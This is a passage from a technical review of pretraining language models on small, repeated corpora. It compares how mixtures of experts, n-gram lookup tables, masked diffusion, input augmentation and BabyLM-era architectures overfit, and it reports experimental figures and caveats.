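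Because of this fall, the loss at one very high repetition count gives little information about where the damage is worst. The fall is not a reason to discard text, since someone with a larger corpus could make fewer passes over it.

### Why experts might overfit

Jha and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with the router. They ran successive saved copies of each model on the same 16,384 tokens and checked how often a token's highest-scoring expert stayed the same from one copy to the next. In a mixture of 64 experts, agreement rose from about 2%, near chance, at step 200 to 60% by step 400, a tenth of the way through training. It was above 95% at the end.

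Routing also settles early in models trained on much more text. In *OLMoE* (2024), up to about 60% of routing choices after 1% of training matched those of the finished model, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports more than 70% agreement with the finished model in most layers by the midpoint of training. These comparisons are stronger evidence than agreement between successive copies, which could be high even if the routing drifted steadily.

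Once the routing has settled, each expert trains on nearly the same tokens in every epoch. With 64 experts and four active, an expert receives a sixteenth of the tokens on average. In 32 passes over 50 million tokens, it trains on about 3 million distinct tokens, 32 times each. The expert is a quarter of the size of a dense feed-forward network, so it has four times as many parameters per distinct training token as the dense network.

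To find out how specialised the experts had become, Jha and colleagues switched them off one at a time in the trained models and measured the rise in loss. Training for 32 passes over the data instead of 1 multiplied the typical rise by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128. The models with more experts also overfitted more.

This evidence is correlational, and specialisation could be a result of overfitting instead of its cause. The router settled early at every level of repetition, including a single pass, where mixtures beat dense models. Adding random noise to the router's input made no clear difference to the loss. A direct test would be to reassign tokens to different experts between epochs, which Jha and colleagues did not try.

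### Regularisers that restored the advantage

Four regularisers greatly reduced the overfitting, and all of them switch off part of the network's output at random:

- Dropout on the output of every attention and feed-forward block.
- Dropout inside the experts only.
- Masking the whole feed-forward or mixture output for a token.
- Masking the output of single experts for a token.

With enough dropout, mixtures did better than dense models even at 64 passes. But strong dropout raised the loss when repetition was low, and no regulariser matched training on the same amount of fresh text. Xue and colleagues had also found dropout much more effective than other common regularisers, and recommended starting it only after a few epochs to keep early learning fast.

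Dropout also reduced the damage from switching off one expert, probably because a network cannot rely on a single expert whose output may be missing, so several experts learn the same useful features. The experiment shows that dropout reduces both overfitting and specialisation, but not that it reduces overfitting by reducing specialisation.

Jha and colleagues conclude that what the experts learn matters more than how fixed the routing is, because dropout helped without loosening the routing. However, they describe the routing inconsistently, as less stable with dropout at 64 passes in one passage and as growing more stable with dropout in another.

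Jha and colleagues found no clear benefit from weight decay, but they tried only values up to 0.4. Kim and colleagues needed 0.8 to 3.2 for dense models trained on 200 million tokens. At Jha and colleagues' learning rate, a weight decay of 0.4 would take more than 4,000 steps to halve a parameter, about as long as their smallest runs lasted. Stronger weight decay might still help mixtures.

When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated academic papers with web text that never repeated, a larger share of web text reduced the damage to predictions of academic text. It did not reduce the damage to predictions of code when they mixed repeated code with fresh web text, perhaps because code has less in common with web text. A small corpus doesn't rule out mixtures altogether, and a mixture won a track of the BabyLM competition.

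### Looking up the last few tokens

An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram lookup table stores a learned vector, a list of numbers, for each n-gram. The tokens determine which vector the model reads, so the table needs no router. For example, after "thanks for all the", a table of pairs supplies a vector for "all the" and a table of triples supplies one for "for all the". In the simplest version, the model adds both vectors to the embedding of "the" before the first layer.

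A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows 67 million pairs and 550 billion triples, too many for each to have its own row. A fixed formula called a hash function therefore converts the token numbers into a row number, and some n-grams share a row. Engram, the design that DeepSeek's model uses, reduces the effect of this sharing by looking up every n-gram with several hash functions. It then joins the retrieved vectors and adjusts them to the current context (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026).

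Lookup tables need little compute because each token reads only a few rows, as Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) point out in *The COUNT*. They can still be very large. In *Forking*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) added one table for pairs of tokens and one for triples to a small transformer, each with about a million rows of 768 numbers. Together the tables held 1.6 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the rest of the network.

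### Losses that part at the end of an epoch

Yu and colleagues came across the problem while AI agents were searching for ways to improve NanoGPT, a small public program for training language models. An agent had added n-gram tables. When a run reached the end of a small corpus and started again, training loss kept falling but validation loss levelled off or rose. The researchers named this "forking" after the shape of the two curves.

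They then reproduced it in a simpler model with a corpus of about 50 million tokens. Validation loss minus training loss was −0.06 nats at the end of the first epoch, 1.20 after the second, 2.73 after the third and 3.92 after the fourth. After nearly six epochs, validation loss was about 6.95 with the tables and 3.34 without them. After 20 epochs, it was 12.8 with the tables, much worse than the 9.01 nats from giving every token the same probability.

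Part of the jump at the first epoch boundary comes from how the gap is measured. In the first epoch, the training text is as new to the model as the validation text, but in later epochs the model has already trained on it. This cannot explain the rise in validation loss.

In the earlier, more complicated model, Yu and colleagues tested whether repetition determined when the losses split. With twice as much text, both the first repeat and the split came twice as late. When they alternated 50 new batches with 50 repeated ones, the losses separated during the repeats and drew together again on new text. In the simpler model, the steps at the epoch boundaries accounted for only about 28% of the gap that built up from the second epoch to the sixth, and the rest grew within epochs.

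### Why rare contexts suffer most

The gap was largest in contexts that were rare in the training text. For token pairs that occurred between 1 and 1,000 times, the gap was roughly proportional to F^−0.25, where F is the number of occurrences in one pass, so a pair ten times as common had a gap about 56% as large.

The model sees only one continuation of a context that occurs once in training. When pairs seen once in training appeared in validation text, 79% of the time their continuation had never followed them in training. This share fell as pairs became more frequent, with an exponent of 0.23, which is nearly the same rate as the gap. The match supports the idea that missing continuations are the problem, but it is a correlation, and the two rates differed more for triples.

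"Petting your" is one of these rare contexts. In the training text, "dog" followed it once and "cat" never did. In held-out text, "dog" followed it ten times and "cat" four times.

A toy vocabulary of three words shows how repetition affects such a context. Suppose the model initially gives "dog" a probability of 0.5, "cat" 0.3 and "horse" 0.2, and can adjust their scores directly with a learning rate of 1. Each time it reads "petting your dog", the score of "dog" rises by 1 minus its probability, and every other score falls by that word's probability.

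| Repeats | P(dog) | P(cat) | P(horse) | Loss if the next word is "dog" | Loss if it is "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 2.58 |

Each repeat multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by e raised to the power 1 − P(dog) + P(cat). That factor is always above 1, so the odds keep growing. Training loss falls towards zero while the loss on "cat" rises without limit.

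Repeated sentences push a model without tables in the same direction, but its contexts share parameters, so sentences such as "feeding your cat" can also make "cat" more likely after "petting your". A table gives "petting your" vectors that few other contexts use, so other sentences do little to counteract the repeats. In the experiment, the model with tables raised the probability of "dog" and lowered that of "cat" over five epochs, while the model without them raised both.

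Averages over the validation text show the same pattern. On continuations that never followed their pair in training, the loss without tables fell from 6.9 to 5.6 nats over the first three epochs, while the loss with tables rose from 7.5 to 9.0.

### Testing the explanation

To test whether each context overfits mainly through its own repeats, Yu and colleagues chose 2% of the three-token contexts at random. During the second epoch, the model still read these contexts but was not trained to predict the tokens that followed them. The average gap in these contexts grew by 0.007 nats, compared with 1.018 in an otherwise identical run with normal training. In another 2% of contexts, which were trained normally in both runs, the average gap grew by about 1.00 nats in each run.

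The test shows that training on a context makes its own gap grow further, but not that excluding the context improves predictions. When the researchers excluded contexts during the third epoch instead, training and validation loss in those contexts rose by similar amounts, 0.45 and 0.38 nats, so the gap hardly changed while the predictions got worse.

Tables appear to make contexts more independent of one another. Without tables, what the model learned from other contexts still carried over to those excluded from the loss. In the excluded contexts, the probability it gave to continuations seen in training rose from 0.22 to 0.39 by the fourth epoch, almost the same as in contexts that stayed in the loss. With tables, this probability fell from 0.43 to 0.40 in excluded contexts and rose to 0.69 in the others.

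The researchers also changed parts of the model after the first epoch and measured the result near the end of the third:

| Change after the first epoch | Gap | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 5.30 |
| Stop training the tables | 3.45 | 5.56 |
| Stop training the rest of the network | 1.23 | |
| Ignore table vectors for contexts seen 8 times or fewer | 0.77 | 4.12 |
| Assign contexts to new rows at each epoch boundary | 0.07 | 4.37 |

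Freezing the tables made the gap larger, so the model can overfit without new information entering the tables. After one epoch, their vectors already distinguish one context from another. The rest of the network can use a vector as a label for "petting your" and learn to predict "dog" whenever that vector appears.

Assigning contexts to new rows broke this link between label and context, and the gap almost disappeared. The routing explanation for mixtures of experts has not yet been tested this way. But the gap was small partly because the training loss was high, at 4.30 nats. A model without tables had a validation loss of about 3.6 at the same point, lower than any of the modified models in the table.

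These interventions show that the tables cause most of the gap in this setting, and that access to vectors for rare contexts contributes to it. There is less direct evidence for the step-by-step account of one continuation crowding out the others, which comes from a calculation for an idealised model. The average losses and several examples agree with that account, but some individual contexts did not behave as predicted.

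### How far the result extends

Yu and colleagues chose settings to make forking easy to see rather than to produce the best model. They trained the tables at 128 times the learning rate of the main network, with no weight decay. The high rate enlarges the effect but does not create it. In an early trial with tables at only twice the main learning rate, the gap near the end of the third epoch was still 1.53 nats, compared with 2.73 at 128 times.

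Most of the experiments, including the exclusion test and the interventions above, used a single seed. The measurements by frequency used three. The choice of seed is very unlikely to explain gaps of several nats, but the exact figures could change with other seeds.

The optimiser may also worsen the damage in rare contexts. The tables were trained with RMSProp, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient size. If RMSProp keeps updating this average while a row is unused, the average falls almost to zero between uses. With the published settings, a row used once in several hundred steps would then move about ten times as far per use as a row used at every step.

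Forking was much milder with more text. A model trained on 994 million tokens with only the table of triples had a gap of 0.22 nats after three epochs. When Yu and colleagues continued training that model for five epochs on about 49 million new tokens from the same source, the gap grew to 2.46 nats. Freezing the table kept it to 0.34, a much better result than in the small-corpus experiment. A likely reason is that each row was used in many more contexts in the larger corpus, so its vector did little to identify any one of them.

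Forking also appeared in a 12-layer model that combined Engram tables with a mixture of experts. After 2,000 steps the gap was 3.32 nats, and ignoring the tables for contexts seen 100 times or fewer reduced it to 0.82. The matching model without tables failed during training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining gap came from the experts.

A table of fixed counts might avoid some of these problems. Magnusson and colleagues propose counting which tokens most often follow each n-gram, leaving out n-grams that are too rare, and building the extra input from those counts. Repeating the corpus would not change the counts, but the main network could still learn to use the resulting vectors as labels, as it did with the frozen tables. The published gains also relied on counts from a corpus of trillions of tokens, which the owner of a small corpus would not have.

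## Hiding part of the input during training

An autoregressive model gets the same prediction problems in every epoch. Each time "Petting your" is followed by "dog", the model learns to assign "dog" a higher probability. A masked diffusion language model hides a different random part of each passage every time, so the same text produces new prediction problems. Some researchers report that such models keep learning from a small corpus for hundreds of epochs. Others have found that autoregressive models can do about as well with stronger regularisation.

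### How masked diffusion works

Each time a passage comes up in training, the program takes four steps:

1. It draws a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with a blank, with probability r.
3. The model predicts the hidden tokens from all the visible ones, on both sides.
4. The program adds up the losses on the hidden tokens and divides the sum by r.

The division makes up for the varying number of blanks. At a rate of 0.1, only about a tenth of the tokens contribute a loss, so each of their losses is multiplied by ten. To write new text, the model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps.

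Three epochs might turn the same sentence into these problems:

| Epoch | Masking rate | Input | To predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | So long and □ for all the □ | thanks, fish |
| 2 | 0.60 | □ long □ □ for □ the □ | So, and, thanks, all, fish |
| 3 | 0.15 | So long and thanks for all □ fish | the |

In "So long, and thanks for all the fish", an autoregressive model always predicts "fish" from the same seven words, and can rely on "thanks for all the" alone. Masking random words during training makes that shortcut fail whenever some of those words are hidden. The model may have to predict any of the eight words from any combination of the other seven, which makes 8 × 2⁷, or 1,024, different problems, compared with eight for the autoregressive model. Many of these problems are nearly identical, so they are far less useful for training than 1,024 new sentences.

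Masked diffusion also needs more computing. Only half of the tokens are hidden on average, so each pass gives less to learn from, and the model has to learn to predict in every order instead of one. By a widely cited estimate, diffusion on fresh text needs 16 times as much computing as autoregressive training to reach the same loss. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a factor of 17.8 with the usual scoring, which averages the loss over random orders of filling in the blanks. In practice, models start with the tokens they predict most confidently, and scoring the same models in that order lowered the factor to 12.8. At the largest computing budget, the fitted curves for the two scoring methods differ by about 0.05 nats, so published diffusion losses are probably slightly too high.

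Newer designs generate text in short blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. They needed 3.0 to 9.6 times as much compute as an autoregressive model, and blocks of four tokens needed the least. These measurements used fresh text, so they don't show whether short blocks resist overfitting as well as full diffusion does.

### When diffusion overtakes

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of web text, for up to 800 epochs. Both kinds used the same transformer design and training settings, and differed only in which positions the model could see and which tokens it had to predict.

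With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The diffusion model used 29 times as much compute. After a single epoch, at the model size suited to one epoch, diffusion had a much higher loss, 10.65 against 7.07. Prabhudesai and colleagues also fitted the effective-data formula to their runs. The constant R* was about 500 for diffusion and 31 for autoregressive models, so repeated tokens stayed useful much longer with diffusion.

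They estimate that the compute needed for diffusion models to catch up with autoregressive ones grows with the number of unique tokens to the power 2.174, so doubling the corpus multiplies it by 4.5. For 100 million tokens, it is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, eleven times what their best autoregressive model used.

Ni and colleagues, in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, used larger corpora. They trained models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens in total, of which between 0.5 and 96 billion were unique. Diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones on multiple-choice tests when at most 1.5 billion tokens were unique. With more unique tokens, diffusion models had not overtaken them by the end of the runs. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one trained on 1.5 billion.

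Diffusion models overtook autoregressive models sooner when the models were larger, and slightly later when the text was of higher quality. On a billion unique tokens, autoregressive models got worse as they grew from 1 to 8 billion parameters, while diffusion models improved. Even the smallest diffusion model beat every autoregressive one.

In the largest comparison, Ni and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion unique Python tokens for about 150 epochs, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. The diffusion model overtook the other model early on one pair of programming tests but caught up only near the end on another pair. The researchers suggest this is because the first pair includes worked examples in the prompt.

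If the formula from Prabhudesai and colleagues held at this scale, diffusion would have needed about 10²⁴ operations to catch up, some 70 times what the Python run used. The formula is based on validation loss, while the Python comparison uses test scores, which can keep improving after the loss starts to rise. Even so, a curve fitted to corpora of at most 100 million tokens is a poor guide to a corpus of 10 billion.

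Diffusion models also overfit, but later than autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no overfitting, but Ni and colleagues did when they trained for up to 1,000 epochs. It began sooner with larger models and smaller corpora, as it usually does in autoregressive models. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) reports a much smaller test on 50 million tokens of simple stories. The autoregressive model began to overfit by its fifth epoch, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended in the seventh.

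### Masking, order or computation

Ni and colleagues attribute the advantage of diffusion models to three things: predicting tokens in any order, doing more computation on each passage, and augmenting the data through masking, which makes many altered copies of each passage. To test augmentation alone, they hid between 10% and 90% of the input tokens of an autoregressive model that still had to predict every next token. Hiding 10% worked best and helped substantially, but the model still performed much worse than diffusion models. Dropout at rates from 10% to 90% also helped but did not close the gap. They concluded that such noise explains only part of the advantage.

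Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage of diffusion models to the variety of token orders these models train on. In their autoregressive models, training on shuffled text lowered the validation loss, but masking and dropout in the attention mechanism did not. With 16 orders, the loss after 100 epochs came close to that of diffusion.

The shuffling was mild, however. Each order came from adding random noise to the token positions, with a standard deviation of at most 15 places in passages of 2,048 tokens, so most tokens stayed near their original neighbours. The model also received no indication of which position it had to predict next. Shuffling of this kind could have acted as another form of noise, so the result is weak evidence that predicting in any order is what matters.

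Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ni and colleagues. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and averaged the scores on six tests:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with tokens hidden as in diffusion | 48.0% |
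| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Hiding tokens gave the autoregressive model almost all of the improvement that diffusion gave, and the two models had nearly the same validation loss. This supports the view that masking was the main cause of the improvement in this experiment. But the improvement was only 1.3 points, and the plain model's scores had begun to fall by about step 30,000 of 43,000, so stopping its training earlier might have removed some of the difference. Dropout improved the score by 4.5 points, almost half of which came from LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage.

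The designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Gao and colleagues had five unique tokens per parameter, and Ni and colleagues one. With more text per parameter, the plain model overfits less and diffusion takes longer to catch up, so Gao and colleagues had a smaller gap to explain. They also drew a new masking rate for each passage, as diffusion does, so their model was sometimes trained on nearly complete text. A model trained with 90% of every passage hidden never gets nearly complete text in training, but has to predict from complete text when tested. This may be why heavy masking helped in one study and did great harm in the other.

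Gao and colleagues showed that a well-regularised autoregressive model can beat a diffusion model after 120 epochs. They did not show that it beats diffusion at its best, which diffusion may need several hundred epochs to reach. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model for 480 epochs on a billion tokens. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation, while the autoregressive model scored 41%. But they had tried masking and dropout on the autoregressive model only one at a time, without also raising weight decay.

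### The comparison with stronger weight decay

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million unique tokens with both the usual weight decay of 0.1 and the much stronger values that suit autoregressive models on a small corpus. The table gives validation losses.

| Training | 140M parameters | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
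| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

Diffusion did much better at every size with the usual weight decay, but the autoregressive models were slightly ahead with strong weight decay. The remaining gaps at the two larger sizes are about as large as the error Wang and colleagues found in the usual diffusion score, so they don't show which approach is better. Xu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for the autoregressive models but not for diffusion.

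With the usual weight decay, the 664-million-parameter diffusion model did worse than the smaller ones. Its loss was lowest at epoch 141 of a planned 500, while the 257-million-parameter model was still near its lowest loss at epoch 483. Strong weight decay restored the larger model's advantage.

Most of the reported advantage of diffusion therefore probably came from comparing it with autoregressive models that had too little regularisation. Masking also regularises the model somewhat, which is why diffusion held up better at default settings. The evidence does not rule out a further benefit from predicting tokens in any order, particularly at the scale of the experiments by Ni and colleagues, which were several times larger and relied mainly on test scores.

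### Altering the input of an autoregressive model

If masking is a regulariser, an autoregressive model might benefit from it while still predicting left to right. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested masking and several other alterations to the training text, using a model with 150 million parameters trained on 75 million tokens. They measured the loss on unaltered text.

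| Alteration | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half the passages to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, usually one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

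Replacing tokens with random ones worked better than blanking them out. Chen and colleagues suggest that a blank marks where information is missing, whereas the model has to work out from the context that a random token is wrong. Blanks also never occur in ordinary text, so a model trained with them gets a different kind of input when tested.

Predicting ahead helped only when the target was usually the next token (about 64% of the time). When all five distances were equally likely, the lowest loss was 4.016, no better than with no alteration. Some methods also interfered with each other. Replacing 15% of tokens while predicting ahead gave a loss of 3.995, much worse than either method alone, presumably because a distant token is already hard to predict from correct text.

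These improvements are over a weakly regularised baseline, with a weight decay of only 0.033. Xu and colleagues started from strong weight decay and 10% dropout, and their improvements were far smaller. Their method, masked-input regularisation, trains on the complete passage and on a copy with up to half of its tokens hidden:

L = L(complete passage) + 0.4 × L(masked copy)

The model predicts every next token in both. Masking lowered the loss by about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion, and it helped in every matched pair of runs across five seeds. At 140 million parameters, close to the size Chen and colleagues used, one pair of runs differed by only 0.003. In small models, much of masking's effect seems to duplicate that of strong weight decay.

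The gain at larger sizes is modest but useful. Xu and colleagues estimate that with 200 to 400 million unique tokens, masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Masking also helped on computer code, even though the settings were chosen for web text. They report a gain of 10 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but this is weak evidence because the model without masking scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

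Selecting which tokens to hide may work better than hiding them at random. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that when training repeats a small specialised corpus, models overfit mainly on predictable tokens, which they learn quickly, while their predictions of less predictable tokens get worse. It proposes using this difference to choose which tokens to suppress, and leaves any general text in the mixture unaltered.

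### The cost of random tokens

Replacing tokens also does some harm because it changes the best prediction. Suppose "the" follows "all" 80% of the time and makes up 5% of the corpus. If 15% of the occurrences of "all" in the training input are random replacements, a model that sees only the previous word should give "the" a probability of 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.69. On unaltered text, this lower probability raises the loss on "the" from 0.22 to 0.37 nats.

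Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, argue that this cost is present from the start of training, while the benefit comes only once the model begins to overfit. They trained 336-million-parameter models on ten corpora, including Korean and Japanese web text, chess games, program code and database records. Most runs lasted about 22 epochs or more, far past the point where validation loss was lowest.

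Replacing 15% of the tokens lowered the average final loss on nine of the ten corpora, although on two collections of database queries the difference was within the noise. On Korean web text, the final loss was 0.93 nats lower, but the lowest loss during training was only 0.06 nats lower, which is less than the variation between seeds. On program code, the lowest loss was slightly worse. Replacing tokens therefore helps much less when training is stopped at the point of lowest loss.

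When Shin and Kim shortened the runs and matched the learning-rate schedule to the new length, replacement raised the loss by 0.06 nats after two epochs on both Korean and Japanese. With the best number of epochs for each method, replacement lowered the loss by 0.16 nats on Korean and 0.08 on Japanese, though the Korean result varied widely between seeds.

Replacement raised the final loss on only one corpus, a set of census records in a fixed format. Nearly everything in it is predictable from context, so pulling predictions towards the corpus average increases the loss more. Shin and Kim measured repetitiveness by how much a text could be compressed, and the records were more repetitive than any of 64 other collections of prose and code. Ordinary text is therefore unlikely to behave the same way.

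Replacement did not stop the models from memorising their training text. On an artificial language, it cut the rise in validation loss by 58%, but the share of 50-token training passages that the model could reproduce exactly increased from 55% to 79%.

Shin and Kim also raised weight decay to 0.5, and replacement still removed 46% of the rise in loss on Korean. But this weight decay was not strong in practice, because at their learning rate it would take about 4,600 steps, or ten epochs, to halve a parameter.

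### A larger model that did not overfit more

In one of their experiments, the usual effect of model size failed to appear. Shin and Kim trained two sizes of model for 32 epochs on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, with one run for each row:

| Parameters | Tokens replaced | Lowest validation loss | Loss after 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 million | None | 4.97 | 7.80 |
| 336 million | None | 4.89 | 7.61 |
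| 134 million | 15% | 4.84 | 6.42 |
| 336 million | 15% | 4.83 | 6.87 |

Without replacement, the larger model had a lower loss at its best point and at the end. The penalty law that Lovelace and colleagues fitted would predict much more overfitting in the larger model, since it has two and a half times as many parameters for the same text.

One possible reason is that both models already had far more capacity than they needed to memorize the corpus. At about 7 bits per token, the corpus contains about 52 million bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter, even the smaller model could store nine times that. Both models may be well past the double-descent peak.

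The difference may also be due to chance. In the main experiment, three runs of the larger model that differed only in their seeds had lowest losses between 4.86 and 5.01 and final losses between 7.29 and 7.53. Those ranges are wider than the gaps between the two sizes. With replacement, the larger model ended 0.45 nats worse, which is the usual pattern. The result is a reason to doubt that overfitting always grows with model size on a very small corpus, but it doesn't show that the larger model is better.

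## Architectures compared on one to a hundred million words

The effect of model size when training on a small corpus depends heavily on regularisation. Researchers found this on the Penn Treebank years before they trained transformers on small corpora.

### A million words of newspaper text

Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, had to keep their LSTM small when they trained it without dropout, because larger ones overfitted. With dropout, larger networks did better:

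| Two-layer LSTM | Units per layer | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 200 | about 5 million | 114.5 |
| 50% dropout | 650 | 20 million | 82.7 |
| 65% dropout | 1,500 | 66 million | 78.4 |

(The first parameter count follows from the width and the usual vocabulary of 10,000 words. The other two come from *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models*, an online list of results.)

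Earlier work applied dropout between layers but not to the state that the network carries from word to word. If every step dropped a random half of that state, a stored number would have about one chance in a million of surviving 20 words. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided this by dropping the same randomly chosen units at every word of a passage. They also applied dropout to the word embeddings. Perplexity fell to 73.4 when they averaged the predictions over many random choices of units, which works rather like an ensemble. Without dropout on the embeddings, the large network's validation perplexity rose to 131 within 30 epochs unless they stopped training early. The small network reached 120.7 without any dropout.

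In 2017 the AWD-LSTM, which drops individual weights from the connections between time steps, reached a perplexity of 57.3 with 24 million parameters. Transformer-XL, a transformer of about the same size, reached 54.5 in 2019 with dropout borrowed from the AWD-LSTM. That is an improvement of 0.05 nats, compared with the AWD-LSTM's improvement of 0.31 nats over the large LSTM of 2014. On this corpus, careful regularisation and training mattered far more than the choice between recurrence and attention.

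### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge has run every year since 2023. Its Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. The best-known test is BLiMP, in which a model should assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "The keys are on the table", than to the same sentence with "is". COMPS tests knowledge of concepts and their properties in the same way. Guessing scores 50% on both. In Entity Tracking, the model has to choose from five answers what a box contains after several moves, so guessing scores 20%.

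BabyLM's rules have allowed at most ten passes over the corpus since 2025, and the 2026 rules keep this limit. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for it in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. Children do not hear the same sentences hundreds of times, and extra passes had raised scores in 2024, which favoured groups with more computing power.

Ten passes over the data may be close to the best number for an ordinary training recipe on very little text. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) reports that, with a million words of Romanian, validation loss was lowest after 8 to 11 epochs for GPT-2 and after about 10 to 15 for GPT-BERT, which also trains by predicting hidden words.

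### GPT-BERT, a hybrid of two objectives

ELC-BERT, a masked language model, won both text tracks in 2023. Such models learn to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. GPT-BERT, which combines masked and autoregressive training in one network, won both tracks in 2024.

The two objectives are hard to combine because they normally predict a word at different positions. If "all" is hidden in "thanks for all the fish", a masked model predicts it at the position of the blank, while an autoregressive model predicts it at the position of "for". GPT-BERT always predicts at the earlier position, so both objectives can use the same output layer. The only other difference is that a position can attend to later words in masked training but not in autoregressive training.

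For the 2025 challenge, Charpentier and colleagues trained three versions on 100 million words, each with a different mixture of objectives. They scored every version in both modes. The table gives the average scores on language tasks.

| Share of autoregressive training | Score in autoregressive mode | Score in masked mode |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 62.7 |
| 6% | 57.8 | 63.0 |

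With only a small share of masked training, the model performed nearly as well in masked mode as the version trained almost entirely that way. No version was trained on only one objective, so the comparison does not show how much mixing them helps. GPT-2, which is purely autoregressive, scored 55.4, but it also had an older architecture and training that the organisers describe as naive.

The balance between autoregressive and masked training can matter more on less text. *Looped GPT-BERT* (Fan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 12-layer version on 7.5 million words. Raising the autoregressive share from half to three quarters raised the BLiMP score from 63.8 to 70.5 but lowered Entity Tracking from 38.7 to 22.9. The paper used one seed, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

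### The winners of 2025

The organisers gave separate awards for language tasks and for human likeness, which includes whether the same words are difficult for the model and for human readers.

| Model | Words | Language tasks | Human likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 10 million | 49.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly masked | 10 million | 57.3 | 9.5 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (language award) | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
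| MoEP (human-likeness award) | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-2 baseline | 100 million | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT baseline, mostly masked | 100 million | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| Simple Diffusion (language award) | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT (human-likeness award) | 100 million | 52.9 | 20.4 |

AMLM-Hard-Decay is a masked model that hides tokens according to how hard they currently are for it to predict. It beat the GPT-BERT baseline by a point. Simple Diffusion won its award but scored 4.6 points below the baseline the organisers trained. The ten-pass cap probably hurt it, since masked diffusion usually needs far more passes to overtake other training methods.

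MoEP is a mixture of experts, the design that overfitted badly when Jha and colleagues repeated their corpus many times. Its award doesn't contradict that result, because the challenge allowed only ten passes, and in Jha and colleagues' experiments mixtures had not yet fallen behind dense models by that point. The award was also for human likeness, where MoEP was helped by a high score for learning words in roughly the order that children do. On language tasks, it scored 4.1 points below GPT-BERT.

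### More computing, and easy text first

The challenge provides mixed evidence on whether more training compute improves scores. The organisers saw a much stronger relationship between the two in 2024 than in 2025, when they found no strong relationship on either text track and a positive one only on a track where a larger model gave feedback. The new cap may explain the change, because it removed one of the main ways to use more compute. The entries also differed in their data, objectives and architectures, so a correlation across them is weak evidence of how more compute would affect any one model.

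Curriculum learning, which usually means ordering the text from easy to hard, was again the most popular approach in 2025, but it has had little success. The organisers of the first challenge described most such attempts as unsuccessful, and Charpentier and colleagues report that the best entries in 2025 changed the architecture or the training objective instead. One risk is that the model forgets earlier text. When Chai and Xiong trained on one portion of a corpus at a time, the model ended with a higher loss on new text.

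Some successful systems change the difficulty of the task during training without sorting the text. The GPT-BERT baselines start by hiding 30% of the tokens in masked training and end with 15%, and their passages grow from 128 to 512 tokens. AMLM-Hard-Decay adapts its masking as it learns. None of the comparisons involving these systems isolates the effect of the schedule.

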